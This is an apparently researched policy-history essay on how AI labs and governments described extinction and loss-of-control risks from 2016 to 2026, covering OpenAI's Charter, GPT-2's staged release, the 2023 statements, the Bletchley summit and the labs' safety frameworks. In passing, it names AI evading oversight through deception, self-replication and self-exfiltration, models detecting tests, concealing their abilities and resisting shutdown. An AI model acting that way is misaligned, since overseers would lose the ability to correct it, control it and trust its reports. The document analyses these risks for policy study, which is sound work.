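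Boeing's reply, written by Manuel Beltran, surprisingly offered more on control than the AI companies' replies did, perhaps because people who build aircraft are used to proving that a product is safe before they sell it. Beltran thought that AGI had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences". He argued that ordinary certification would fail for a machine that keeps learning, because tests can show some of what it will do but can never prove that it will do nothing wrong. He proposed licensing AI systems as states license drivers, based on statistics from many trials. He also wanted a small, fixed core inside each system that nobody could override, and separate hardware that would shut down a machine when it misbehaved. His example was a military drone helicopter that "went rogue" over Washington in 2010 when its standard safeguards failed.

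The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, dismissed "hypothetical fears of rogue AI," saying they assume machines can become conscious. This misstates the worry, which does not depend on consciousness. Nate Soares of MIRI explained in his own reply that researchers feared a machine that pursues its programmed goal too well when the goal is not quite what people meant, not one that wakes up and rebels.

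The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) made a better case for doubt. It argued that recent successes in narrow tasks such as Go had led people to think that machines had general intelligence. But it also called safety research urgent, and asked the government to consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in settings where people could not keep up, such as high-speed trading.

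The sceptics at the AAAI were more open to restrictions than the people who feared extinction. Bostrom's institute at Oxford told the White House that regulating AI because of long-term dangers would be "extremely premature and undesirable", and MIRI also advised against broad regulation. FLI asked for at least 5% of AI funding to go to making systems safe, aligned and understandable, which would have been about $55 million of the government's unclassified AI research spending in 2015. Kentaro Toyama, a University of Michigan professor who had no laboratory of his own, wanted licences, government oversight and stiff penalties for high-risk systems. He expected private corporations to build the most dangerous AI and to resist regulation "ferociously".

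The worried institutes had reasonable grounds for holding back, since they thought the dangerous systems might be decades away. They may also have wanted to stay on good terms with the researchers they were trying to persuade. Bostrom's institute said it had informally advised DeepMind and OpenAI.

Opponents of regulation pointed to what developers had set up as evidence that government did not need to intervene. The Chamber of Commerce praised companies "like Google" for creating AI ethics boards that went beyond what the law required, though one of those boards was secret. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, cited OpenAI, then less than a year old, as a sign that the private sector was "ahead of the curve".

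### Overpopulation on Mars

The best-known sceptic inside industry was Andrew Ng, chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. He had helped create Google's main deep-learning project (Harris, 2015, *Baidu’s chief scientist explains why computers won’t take over the world*). In a May 2015 interview, reposted by the blog Ciencia en Canoa (2015), Ng compared the fear of evil AI to a fear of overpopulation on Mars. He said people might settle the planet in a few hundred years, but nobody had yet set foot on it, so "how can we productively worry about this problem now?"

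Andrew Ng told a conference the following March that the real threat was to jobs (Higginbotham, 2016, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*). In Stanford's *Andrew Ng*, he also complained that hype about evil AI whitewashed the technology's actual effects on society. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, called doomsday talk about AI irresponsible in 2017.

Ng's argument has two parts. The first is that nobody can do much about a machine that does not exist yet, and this is a good point. Legg had admitted the same in 2011, when he called it a chicken-and-egg problem and warned that abstract analysis of AGI would be "very shaky".

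Ng was overconfident about the second part, the date. He said in the same answer that he did not know what would happen in five years, so he had little basis for putting the danger several hundred years away. If Legg's date of 2028 was even roughly right, the field needed to begin at once. The two men differed mostly in their forecasts, and Legg's has held up far better.

Ng's complaint about whitewashing does not fit OpenAI's reply to the White House, which predicted worse job losses than he did. (Whether developers had other motives for warning about catastrophe is a later subject.)

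### The promise to stop competing

OpenAI wrote down its strategy in April 2018. In the Charter, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and named humanity as the party to which it owed its main duty. It also named a danger that few companies mention in public, which was that the last stage of AGI development might become a race without time for adequate precautions. It then made this promise:

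- if another project came close to building AGI before OpenAI did,
- and that project was "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious",
- OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it.

A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. The details would depend on the case.

No law required OpenAI to promise that it would stop competing with a careful rival that was ahead, and keeping the promise could have required a large sacrifice. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether the rival was ahead and careful enough, so the promise binds only in the mildest case, when OpenAI is behind and trusts the leader. If two laboratories each have a 60% chance of building AGI within two years, and the staff of each believe that theirs is the more careful one, neither stops. If the leader is plainly reckless, the promise does not apply, and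 OpenAI's staff have an extra reason to speed up, although this is the race in which haste would do the most damage.

The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026. The newer *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) contains no such promise. It says only that OpenAI may at times need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" before going further.

Elsewhere in the Charter, OpenAI committed itself to staying "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". This is Altman's email again in more careful language. The argument for it runs roughly as follows:

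1. Somebody will build AGI whatever the careful people do.
2. Whoever builds it first will have great influence over how it turns out.
3. Careful people should therefore try to be first, or at least near the front.

There is also a practical argument for it, because researchers need access to the strongest models to test safety methods on them, and outsiders have seldom had full access.

The objection is that even a careful new laboratory adds to the competition. Suppose a laboratory needs eighteen months to test a dangerous system and leads its nearest rival by two years. It can finish testing and still go first. If a new laboratory with excellent intentions then closes the gap to six months, the leader has to skip a year of testing or let the newcomer go first, and the newcomer faces the same choice. FLI had made this point to the White House in 2016, writing that people who believe they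 are in a single race to the finish "will have more incentives to cut corners on safety and control". It recommended that developers work together across companies and countries instead.

The argument for being first depends on the premise that AI could not be stopped. Altman thought this was "almost definitely" true, but the founders of these companies never really tested it, for example by asking governments to hold everyone back, and OpenAI's 2016 reply did nearly the opposite. Believing the premise also tends to make it true, because each new laboratory gives the next founders another reason to think that AGI is coming anyway.

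Staying at the forefront of AI research was also expensive. In March 2019, Brockman and Sutskever's *The OpenAI Mission* announced OpenAI LP, a new legal structure designed "in particular to raise more capital". Microsoft invested $1 billion that year. OpenAI had initially promised research "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", but within four years it had investors who would want a return.

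### The model that was too dangerous to release

OpenAI first acted on its fears in February 2019, when it withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2, a decision that somewhat hurt its reputation. It had trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from the internet, and the model could write a page or more of fairly coherent prose. OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that people might use the full model for fake news, impersonation, spam and phishing. It released a much smaller version and called the decision an experiment. These fears of misuse were modest compared with anything in the Charter.

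The delay annoyed many researchers. VentureBeat reported that outsiders could not fully check the results, and an article in The Gradient, *OpenAI*, urged OpenAI to publish the model. OpenAI conceded that others could reproduce the model, but it hoped the delay would give researchers time to agree on norms for publishing.

OpenAI then released GPT-2 in stages, so that people could study each size before the next one came out. The first version, in February, had 117 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Versions with 345 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion followed in May, August and November. Before the last release, researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate how credible the model's writing was. The largest version scored 6.91 out of 10 and the next largest 6.72, so releasing the largest seemed to add little risk. Terrorism specialists at the Middlebury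 Institute found that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the largest model's text, which the company thought was too low to rely on alone. OpenAI wrote in its final report that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

Altman now calls the worry about GPT-2 "misplaced", though he credits it with leading OpenAI to release its models step by step. He is right about the model, but the release procedure was more important because it was an early trial of something like the safety frameworks that developers published later. OpenAI consulted outsiders but made every decision itself. One of its reasons for releasing the 345-million-parameter version was that many others could already train something similar. A company that reasons this way will release more dangerous models as its rivals catch up, even if nobody has found a defence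 against them.

### Anthropic, and who could say no

Three of the people who signed the GPT-2 announcement, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, soon left to start a rival, Anthropic, which dates its founding to the beginning of 2021. At least nine other OpenAI employees joined the Amodei siblings, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021). Waters and Kruppa (2021) reported in *Rebel AI group raises record cash after machine learning schism* that the split followed disagreements over OpenAI's direction after the Microsoft investment. Anthropic started as an alternative to OpenAI, which had itself started as an alternative to Google, the owner of DeepMind. Within eleven years, people worried about AI had founded three of the leading companies building it. This is the pattern that the objection about racing predicts,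 though nobody can know whether AI would have advanced more slowly without OpenAI and Anthropic.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first large funding round. In 2011 he had told a conference in Copenhagen that AI superior to humans would wipe people out, according to *Will AI cause the extinction of humans?* (2011), a post on the physicist's blog Backreaction. In its launch statement, Anthropic (2021) called itself "an AI safety and research company" and said that it would make large AI systems more "steerable, interpretable, and robust", where interpretable means that people can find out why a system does what it does. The statement did not mention extinction, a date or a race. The founders may have thought such language unhelpful in a funding announcement, so its absence may not mean that they were unconcerned.

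Dario Amodei's stated goal was to build "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems". This goal combined the two remedies, which were hard to separate in practice. The team's list of its members' earlier work included *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, GPT-3, a much stronger successor to GPT-2, and research on learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Researchers had developed it partly to align AI. OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT, and it helped turn an erratic text generator into a product that millions of people wanted.

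By the end of 2022, the developers had research teams, published methods, a charter and one completed experiment in cautious release. These were real achievements, and most governments had done less. But the developers had chosen nearly everyone who checked them. Google selected its own ethics board and did not publish the members' names. OpenAI's non-profit board could in principle overrule the business, but no outsider could make it enforce the Charter. Cornell and Middlebury could study GPT-2 but had no power to block its release. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, neither American nor British law required it to show the model to a regulator first.

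## Why did extinction and loss of control enter official documents in 2023?

Murray (2023) wrote for the University of California that more than 100 million people were using ChatGPT by January 2023, two months after OpenAI released it. In February, a Microsoft chatbot told a journalist to leave his wife. On 14 March, OpenAI announced GPT-4, a stronger model that scored higher than most candidates on the admission test for American law schools and on several other exams.

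The UK government later used a puzzle to show how quickly OpenAI's models had improved. The user asks how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail so that they stay up. GPT-2, which OpenAI had hesitated to release in 2019, produced a rambling answer about finding people to work with. GPT-3 suggested putting the eggs on a book and then standing the bottle on the eggs. GPT-4 suggested laying the book flat and arranging the eggs on it in a three-by-three square.

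Eight days after GPT-4 came out, people began signing *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute. The institute's 2015 appeal had been mild, but this time the signatories asked every lab to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not. They asked whether people should "risk loss of control of our civilization", and also asked about propaganda and jobs. They cited both Nick Bostrom's book on superintelligence and a paper on the present harms of language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and others. Gebru is a prominent critic of talk about extinction.

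The signatories also cited OpenAI's own statement that "at some point" it might be important for the most advanced projects to get independent review before training new systems, and to limit how fast they added computing power. They replied, "We agree. That point is now." No leading lab announced a pause.

On 1 May Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies systems like ChatGPT, said he had left Google so that he could speak about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) reports that he used to think machines smarter than people were at least 30 to 50 years away, and quotes him as saying, "Obviously, I no longer think that." Many of his warnings were about nearer-term problems, such as fake images and lost jobs, but he also wanted scientists not to expand AI further until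 they understood whether they could control it. In 2016 White House officials had justified waiting by citing the field's belief that general AI was decades away, which one of its most respected members no longer held.

When Sam Altman testified to a Senate subcommittee on 16 May, the opening statements showed how unsettled the subject still was (Hendrix, 2023, published in *Transcript*). Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, said "perhaps the biggest nightmare" was the loss of huge numbers of jobs. Senator Josh Hawley wondered whether AI would turn out like the printing press or the atom bomb. The scientist Gary Marcus worried about AI's effect on elections. Christina Montgomery of IBM asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself.

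Altman suggested that the government license and test models "above a threshold of capabilities", and PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023) reported that he would give the job to a new American or global agency. He did not mention extinction in his opening statement. When senators pressed him on his worst fear, he mostly avoided specifics, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023). But he later proposed blocking any model that could "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild", meaning copy itself and escape its developer's computers.

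### One sentence

Two weeks later Altman signed a much starker text, the *Statement on AI Risk*. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the one-sentence statement on 30 May, declaring that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers explained that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that they wanted to create "common knowledge" that many experts took those risks seriously, so that each worried person would know about the others.

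IT Brew (2023) counted more than 350 signatories. They included Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, as well as Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists. Shane Legg, who had told an interviewer in 2011 that AI was his "number 1 risk", signed too, as did an American congressman, Taiwan's digital minister and several professors at Chinese universities. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) notes that Meta's leaders had not signed. They included Yann LeCun, Meta's research chief, who had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Hinton and Bengio.

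The sentence answers only one of the four questions used in this comparison. It names the harm, but gives no cause, date or remedy beyond making its prevention a priority. People could therefore sign it whether they feared terrorists with an engineered virus or a superintelligence that nobody could switch off. David Krueger, the Cambridge researcher who had proposed a single sentence, wanted something short enough to win broad agreement. The pause letter illustrates the difficulty of winning such agreement for a definite remedy, since none of the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

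The same vagueness made the sentence easy for politicians to use, because they could repeat it and add whatever cause and remedy they already preferred.

### What officials did with the word

Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, responded within days that his government was "looking very carefully at this". The first substantial official text was the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), a list of eight voluntary commitments that seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, accepted on 21 July. The first commitment was to red-team their models, which means having insiders and outsiders attack them to find dangerous behaviour. Testers would check whether the models could help with biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hack, control physical systems or "self-replicate". They would also check for bias.

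The White House's voluntary commitments of July 2023 list self-replication among the risks, but not extinction. Altman had raised his worry about self-replication in the Senate two months earlier, and by the end of October the G7 had included it in the Hiroshima code in almost the same words. As Ee and O'Brien point out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, the White House explicitly aimed the commitments at frontier models. Commitments about particular models cover only those more powerful overall than any then on the market, which excluded GPT-4. The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulations on much the same issues came into force.

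Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, was the first of these leaders to quote the sentence in a major speech. In her annual address to the European Parliament on 13 September, von der Leyen (2023) read it out word for word. She said AI was "moving faster than even its developers anticipated" and Europe had "a narrowing window of opportunity" to guide it. She then asked Parliament to finish the AI Act, proposed a global scientific panel like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), and offered AI start-ups time on Europe's supercomputers. The danger was new to her speeches, but she reminded members that she had promised legislation on AI when she sought the job, and the Commission had drafted the AI Act more than a year before ChatGPT existed.

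The British government did the most background research. Its Government Office for Science worked on a paper about future risks from April to September, with help from more than 50 experts. The paper, Government Office for Science (2023), was published that October with two companion papers, one of which drew on intelligence assessments. According to The Journal's *Insufficient evidence to rule out threat to humanity from AI* (2023), the officials reported that many experts saw an existential threat as a risk of "very low likelihood and few plausible routes". To pose such a threat, an AI system would have to outpace people's countermeasures, gain control of critical systems and avoid being switched off. The officials nevertheless concluded that there was not enough evidence to rule it out.

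Saying that the evidence is insufficient to rule out extinction is a weak claim, since the same is true of many things. It matters because it shifted the burden of proof. In 2016, White House officials had expected people worried about extinction to show that it was likely before it affected policy. British officials in 2023 instead asked for proof that it would not happen, which nobody could provide.

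In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, delivered at the Royal Society in London on 26 October, Sunak (2023) said that terrorists might use AI to build weapons and that, in "the most unlikely but extreme cases", humanity could lose control of AI completely. He quoted the extinction sentence in full, then told listeners that they need not lose sleep over it "right now". He acknowledged that some experts thought it would never happen, but said leaders had a duty to act because the consequences would be so serious and so many of the leading developers had issued warnings.

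Sunak would not "rush to regulate", however, because he doubted that anyone could write sensible laws for a technology that people did not fully understand. Governments do this fairly often. A law on new medicines, for example, can require the manufacturer to show that a drug is safe enough before selling it, even if no one fully understands how the drug works. Sunak himself said that companies should not be "marking their own homework", and he was funding people who could check their work, but he did not require companies to submit it.

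Four days later, President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023). In its statement of purpose, he listed fraud, discrimination, disinformation, lost jobs, weaker competition and risks to national security. Loss of control appears further down, in the definition of a "dual-use foundation model". This is a large general model that could seriously threaten security or public health, for example by helping amateurs make weapons, by enabling powerful cyberattacks, or by "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". It was the one description of loss of control that year with a legal duty attached, because the order required companies that developed such models to report on their training and safety tests. The duty lasted until 20 January 2025, when President Trump rescinded the order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling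 Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### Bletchley

Sunak had called the first global summit on AI safety for 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park. He wanted an agreed statement on the risks and invited China, against the advice of some critics. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States, China, India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia, endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government.

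The Bletchley Declaration warned of the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. It said harm might come from misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and it named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of particular concern. A week earlier, Sunak had spoken of humanity losing control of AI completely. The phrase "issues of control" could cover that scenario or a minor malfunction.

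| Text, 2023 | Worst harm named | Cause | When | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, March | Loss of control of civilization | A race between labs | Already urgent | A pause of at least six months, then regulators |
| Center for AI Safety, May | Extinction | None given | No date | "A global priority" |
| The White House, July | Weapons, hacking, self-replication | Misuse and dangerous abilities | From the next models on | Voluntary tests |
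| von der Leyen, September | Extinction, in a quotation | Fast progress | A "narrowing window" | The AI Act and a global panel |
| Sunak, October | Extinction, in a quotation | Misuse or superintelligence | No cause for lost sleep "right now" | State testing without new law |
| Federal Register (Biden's order), October | Mass-casualty weapons, evasion of human control | Irresponsible use and dangerous abilities | No date | Standards, tests and reports |
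| UK government (Bletchley), November | "Catastrophic" harm | Misuse or "issues of control" | No date | Research, testing and cooperation |

The strength of the wording depended more on who had to agree to it than on when in the year it was written. The White House left extinction out in July, and von der Leyen mentioned it again in September. Leaders speaking for themselves could mention extinction, though both did so by quoting somebody else. Drafters used milder terms in texts that companies had to accept, governments had to sign or agencies had to carry out. In the European Parliament in 2017 and the EU's expert group in 2019, the strongest language had also appeared only in drafts.

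"Catastrophic" is weaker than "extinction", but it was still much stronger than anything the same governments had signed before. Neither the OECD's 2019 principles nor UNESCO's 2021 recommendation contained similar language.

The proposed remedies weakened much more than the descriptions of harm did. In March, thousands of people asked for a verifiable pause, enforced by governments if necessary. In May, the head of OpenAI asked for licences. In November, the participants at Bletchley encouraged developers to provide "context-appropriate transparency" and resolved to understand the risks and "as appropriate act". They did say that developers of unusually powerful systems had "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety.

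### Testers without powers

According to Kraus, the British government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce early in 2023, and the taskforce became its AI Safety Institute. The original name did not mention safety. Sunak said the money was more than any other country was spending on AI safety. But in the same speech he announced another £100 million for using AI against disease, and promoted almost £1 billion for a supercomputer and £2.5 billion for quantum computers. The United States launched its own safety institute that November.

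Sunak (2023) said in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* that only the companies had tested new models for safety until then. Governments and companies would now test them together before release, but the companies still decided what to show the institutes. Sunak wanted British evaluators to be ready for the models due in 2024. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the EU and ten companies as participants in this agreement. The list includes Meta, whose leaders had not signed the sentence about extinction, but not China, which had helped describe the danger. Sunak called the participating governments "like-minded".

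At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, leaders named innovation and inclusivity as aims alongside safety. One group of ministers described loss of control more precisely than anyone had at Bletchley. They agreed to work on thresholds for severe risk, and their examples included models that evade human oversight by manipulating or deceiving people, or by copying and adapting themselves without permission. Sixteen companies also made commitments, which the next section covers. That autumn, the American government announced an international network of safety institutes.

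The Bletchley summit also led to a scientific assessment, which von der Leyen and Sunak had both modelled on the IPCC. Bengio agreed to chair the first report, which had to describe a danger that some of Bengio's colleagues considered imaginary.

Yoshua Bengio, Arvind Narayanan, Sara Hooker, Paul Christiano and four others, who disagree widely about how worried to be, reviewed *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023), the UK government's discussion paper for the AI Safety Summit. The paper includes a notice that it represents neither government policy nor the reviewers' views. On the likelihood of losing control, the officials wrote that "many experts" thought it very low and that "many experts" thought it a real possibility, without indicating which group was larger.

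The official documents were more helpful when they separated two ways people could lose control of AI. People might hand over more and more decisions to AI because it is cheaper or works better, until taking them back becomes too difficult. Or an AI system might itself work to reduce human control, which would require both a tendency to do so and the ability to overcome people's countermeasures.

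An AI system could be disposed to undermine human control because a malicious user instructed it to, or because it had a goal that its developers never intended. The UK government noted that researchers had seen many unintended goals in laboratory tests, but it found only early signs that systems had the ability to undermine control. In one online study, 1,500 people wrote about a topic with help from an opinionated model, and afterwards agreed with its opinion noticeably more often. No system could yet survive and copy itself on the internet unaided, though some could do parts of the task.

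Bengio's group published an interim version of the International AI Safety Report shortly before the Seoul summit, a full edition in January 2025 and a second in February 2026. The 2025 edition reported broad agreement that existing systems could not cause a loss of control, but disagreement about later ones. Some experts thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but bad enough to deserve attention. The 2026 edition noted that models had become better at telling a test from real use, which makes the tests harder to trust, but it still left the dispute about likelihood open. This is an honest way to report the disagreement, but it gives governments no estimate to use in budgeting.

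### Which explanation fits the order of events?

All this happened in 2023 because of ChatGPT. But officials came to worry about extinction in particular more because of the work of a small network of researchers over the previous decade than because of anything that happened that spring.

Public awareness of AI probably mattered as much as its capabilities. GPT-4 was far better than its predecessors, and Hinton said the speed of progress had changed his mind. But GPT-3 had been available since 2020 without prompting any summits, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users before GPT-4 was released. Hawley told the Senate hearing that it could not have taken place a year earlier because the technology "had not burst into public consciousness".

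But seeing what a chatbot could do did not show politicians which risks to worry about. Blumenthal had opened the hearing with remarks that ChatGPT wrote and separate voice-cloning software read in his voice, yet he still worried most about jobs. Left to themselves, most politicians might well have gone no further than jobs or disinformation.

Some people were already worried about extinction and loss of control before 2023. The Future of Life Institute had been organising letters on AI since 2015, and its pause letter cited standard works in the field, including books by Bostrom, Russell and Max Tegmark and papers on power-seeking AI. British ministers had used this network's vocabulary in 2021, when they wrote about "non-aligned" AGI. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI and found many of their claims unsubstantiated, correctly trace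 language from the two open letters to von der Leyen's speech. Their account of American politics is less convincing. They say that Vice President JD Vance's ties to the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen helped bring existential risk to the centre of policymaking, but Kraus quotes Vance dismissing "hand-wringing about safety" in 2025.

The network does not explain why these risks entered official documents in 2023. Bostrom's institute, MIRI and the Future of Life Institute all wrote to the White House in 2016, and officials there understood the argument but set it aside. Officials would probably have set aside the next seven years of papers too if the public had not been using ChatGPT.

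Senior scientists made the fear of extinction from AI respectable. Von der Leyen and Sunak both introduced the one-sentence statement on extinction risk as a warning from hundreds of experts, and it would have carried less weight without Hinton and Bengio. But their signatures cannot have started the British effort, because the taskforce money came early in the year and the Government Office for Science began work in April, before Hinton had left Google and before the statement existed. Scientists also disagreed about the risk, as LeCun's absence from the signatories showed. When Sunak explained why leaders had to act, he said that "so many of the biggest developers" were giving the warning. He seems to have been persuaded most by the developers' own fears.

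The companies' influence is clearest in the details. Seven companies had accepted the White House's list of dangers, which then shaped the Hiroshima code. The focus on future models also suited firms with products already on sale, though whether the companies warned out of sincerity or self-interest is a separate question. Governments adopted the companies' description of the danger but mostly declined the strictest remedy that one of them had proposed. Congress never created the licensing agency Altman had asked for, and by May 2025 he was telling senators that regulation must not "slow us down", as Fortune (2025) reported.

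Britain held the summit because it wanted a diplomatic role, which probably also explains some of the hurry. Sunak's speech emphasized the world's first AI safety institute, the first global summit and the first international statement on the risks. He said that leadership in safe AI would attract jobs and investment. A host that wants China, the United States and India to sign the same statement also has a good reason to prefer "catastrophic" to "extinction".

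But Britain did not persuade the White House to list self-replicating models in July, and von der Leyen proposed an IPCC for AI six weeks before Sunak did. British concern also outlasted Sunak's need for a successful summit. In October 2025, more than a year after Sunak left office, the head of the security service MI5 named "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control" as a potential future risk, in a speech that the House of Lords Library quotes. He added that he was not forecasting Hollywood movie scenarios.

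## How have developers described the risks since 2023, and what rules did they set themselves?

In February 2023, less than three weeks before OpenAI announced GPT-4, Sam Altman wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that OpenAI would operate as if the risks of AGI were "existential". He acknowledged that some people in the field considered these risks fictitious and said he would be delighted if they were right. To address the risks, he proposed releasing stronger models gradually, so that people had time to adapt to each one.

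Anthropic published *Core Views on AI Safety* two weeks later. The company did not know how hard it would be to align very capable AI, so it described three possibilities. If things went well, existing methods such as learning from human feedback would be largely enough. If the problem was harder, catastrophe was a real danger, but a lot of research might avert it. At worst, nobody could make such systems safe, and Anthropic's job would be to collect the evidence and warn that nobody should finish building them.

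In May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that AI could conceivably exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years. They proposed an international inspection body like the one for nuclear energy. In July, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a new team to work on aligning superintelligence, but it disbanded the team within a year.

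These posts were more explicit about timing than almost anything governments signed that year, but they described the risks in terms like "existential", which an engineer could not test for before a release. Over the next year, three leading labs published rules that people could apply to a particular model: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

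### From a danger to a test

All three are frontier safety frameworks, and they work in roughly the same way. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, and was still current in early December, provides an example:

1. The developer chooses a dangerous ability. One of Anthropic's choices is helping people make chemical or biological weapons.
2. It sets a capability threshold. A model crosses this one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage.
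3. It tests the model. Testers might compare how far novices get in planning such a weapon with the model and with only the internet.
4. It applies safeguards. Anthropic runs separate programs, called classifiers, that block dangerous questions and answers. It also pays outsiders to find ways around them and protects the model's files from theft.
5. It decides whether to go ahead. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer judge whether the risk assessment is adequate, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic created to oversee its mission.

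The third step is the most fragile, because a model can fail a test that it would have passed with better prompting. When Anthropic (2026) reviewed its first year under the policy, it admitted that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step, and that one round had finished three days late. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It then doubled the permitted interval between full rounds of tests to six months, arguing that rushing made the tests worse.

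The policy nevertheless changed what customers received. In May 2025, Anthropic put its stronger safeguards on a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model would help with such weapons, though it had not shown that the model was dangerous. British officials had shifted the burden of proof in the same way in 2023, but Anthropic's decision also brought the expense of extra safeguards.

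Eight days before that release, Anthropic had also amended the policy so that the matching security standard no longer required it to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It reasoned that the main danger came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, not from a few employees stealing one. That reasoning is sensible enough, but weakening a requirement so soon before having to meet it invites suspicion, and nobody outside Anthropic had to approve the change.

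### What sixteen companies promised in Seoul

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They would state the point at which a severe risk became intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below that point.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an American non-profit that tests advanced models, lists twelve developers with published policies. All of them except Magic and NVIDIA were among the original sixteen, so ten of the sixteen are on the list. The six missing companies are IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral, Samsung, Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute and the Chinese developer Zhipu, now called Z.ai. Ten out of sixteen is respectable for a promise with no penalty for breaking it. But this is only a count of documents,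 and xAI, Elon Musk's company, had only a draft ready by the deadline.

The documents also vary widely in what they cover. In February 2025, Meta set thresholds for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological weapons. It promised to stop developing a model that could uniquely enable a catastrophe in one of these areas if it found no way to reduce the risk, but it set no threshold for a model that escapes human control.

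xAI did include loss of control, and put a number on it. Under its framework of August 2025, a model was acceptable if it lied less than half the time on MASK, a published test of whether models lie under pressure. The rule is admirably exact, but it would let through a model that lies 49% of the time, and a good score on MASK would reveal little about whether people could switch the model off.

Microsoft's framework, also from February 2025, covered weapons, cyberattacks and models that act autonomously. Its draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models, from September 2026, ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. THE Journal, an education technology magazine, reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) that the draft requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft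 had not yet used the draft in training and expected a revised version to guide development from 2027.

The code describes how the model itself should behave, whereas a capability threshold restricts what the company may do with the model. Managers can obey a threshold even if they do not understand the model, but the code works only if training works, which people who fear loss of control doubt. Its ranking is still useful, because a developer that rewards finished tasks above everything else is teaching its models to get around obstacles, some of which will be people.

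### Risks that came and went

OpenAI's first framework, in December 2023, covered cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and models that act autonomously. In April 2025 it dropped persuasion. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) noted that recent models had already reached "medium" risk in that category. OpenAI said it would instead manage this risk by restricting political campaigning and lobbying in its terms of service and watching for violations, according to Fortune (2025).

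Five months after OpenAI dropped this danger, Google DeepMind added it to the third version of its AI safety framework. The new version set a threshold for models with manipulative abilities that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviours" in high-stakes settings, as quoted in iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*. The two companies had much the same research to draw on, so the choice of categories depends on judgement as well as evidence.

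OpenAI again listed manipulation as a risk in May 2026, when its *Frontier Governance Framework* included headings for "harmful manipulation" and "loss of control". OpenAI (2026) explained that it wrote this second document to show how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. The document lists more dangers than the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI said remained the foundation.

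Developers have been similarly inconsistent about self-replication. In 2023, the White House and the G7 both listed it among the dangers of advanced AI. Anthropic had a threshold for it at the time, but in October 2024 downgraded the threshold to a "checkpoint" that triggers more tests, because it no longer thought that the levels of ability it had first considered required stronger safeguards. In April 2025, OpenAI created separate categories for self-replication and for models that conceal their abilities, but it listed both as risks for further research, without the binding thresholds it set for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself.

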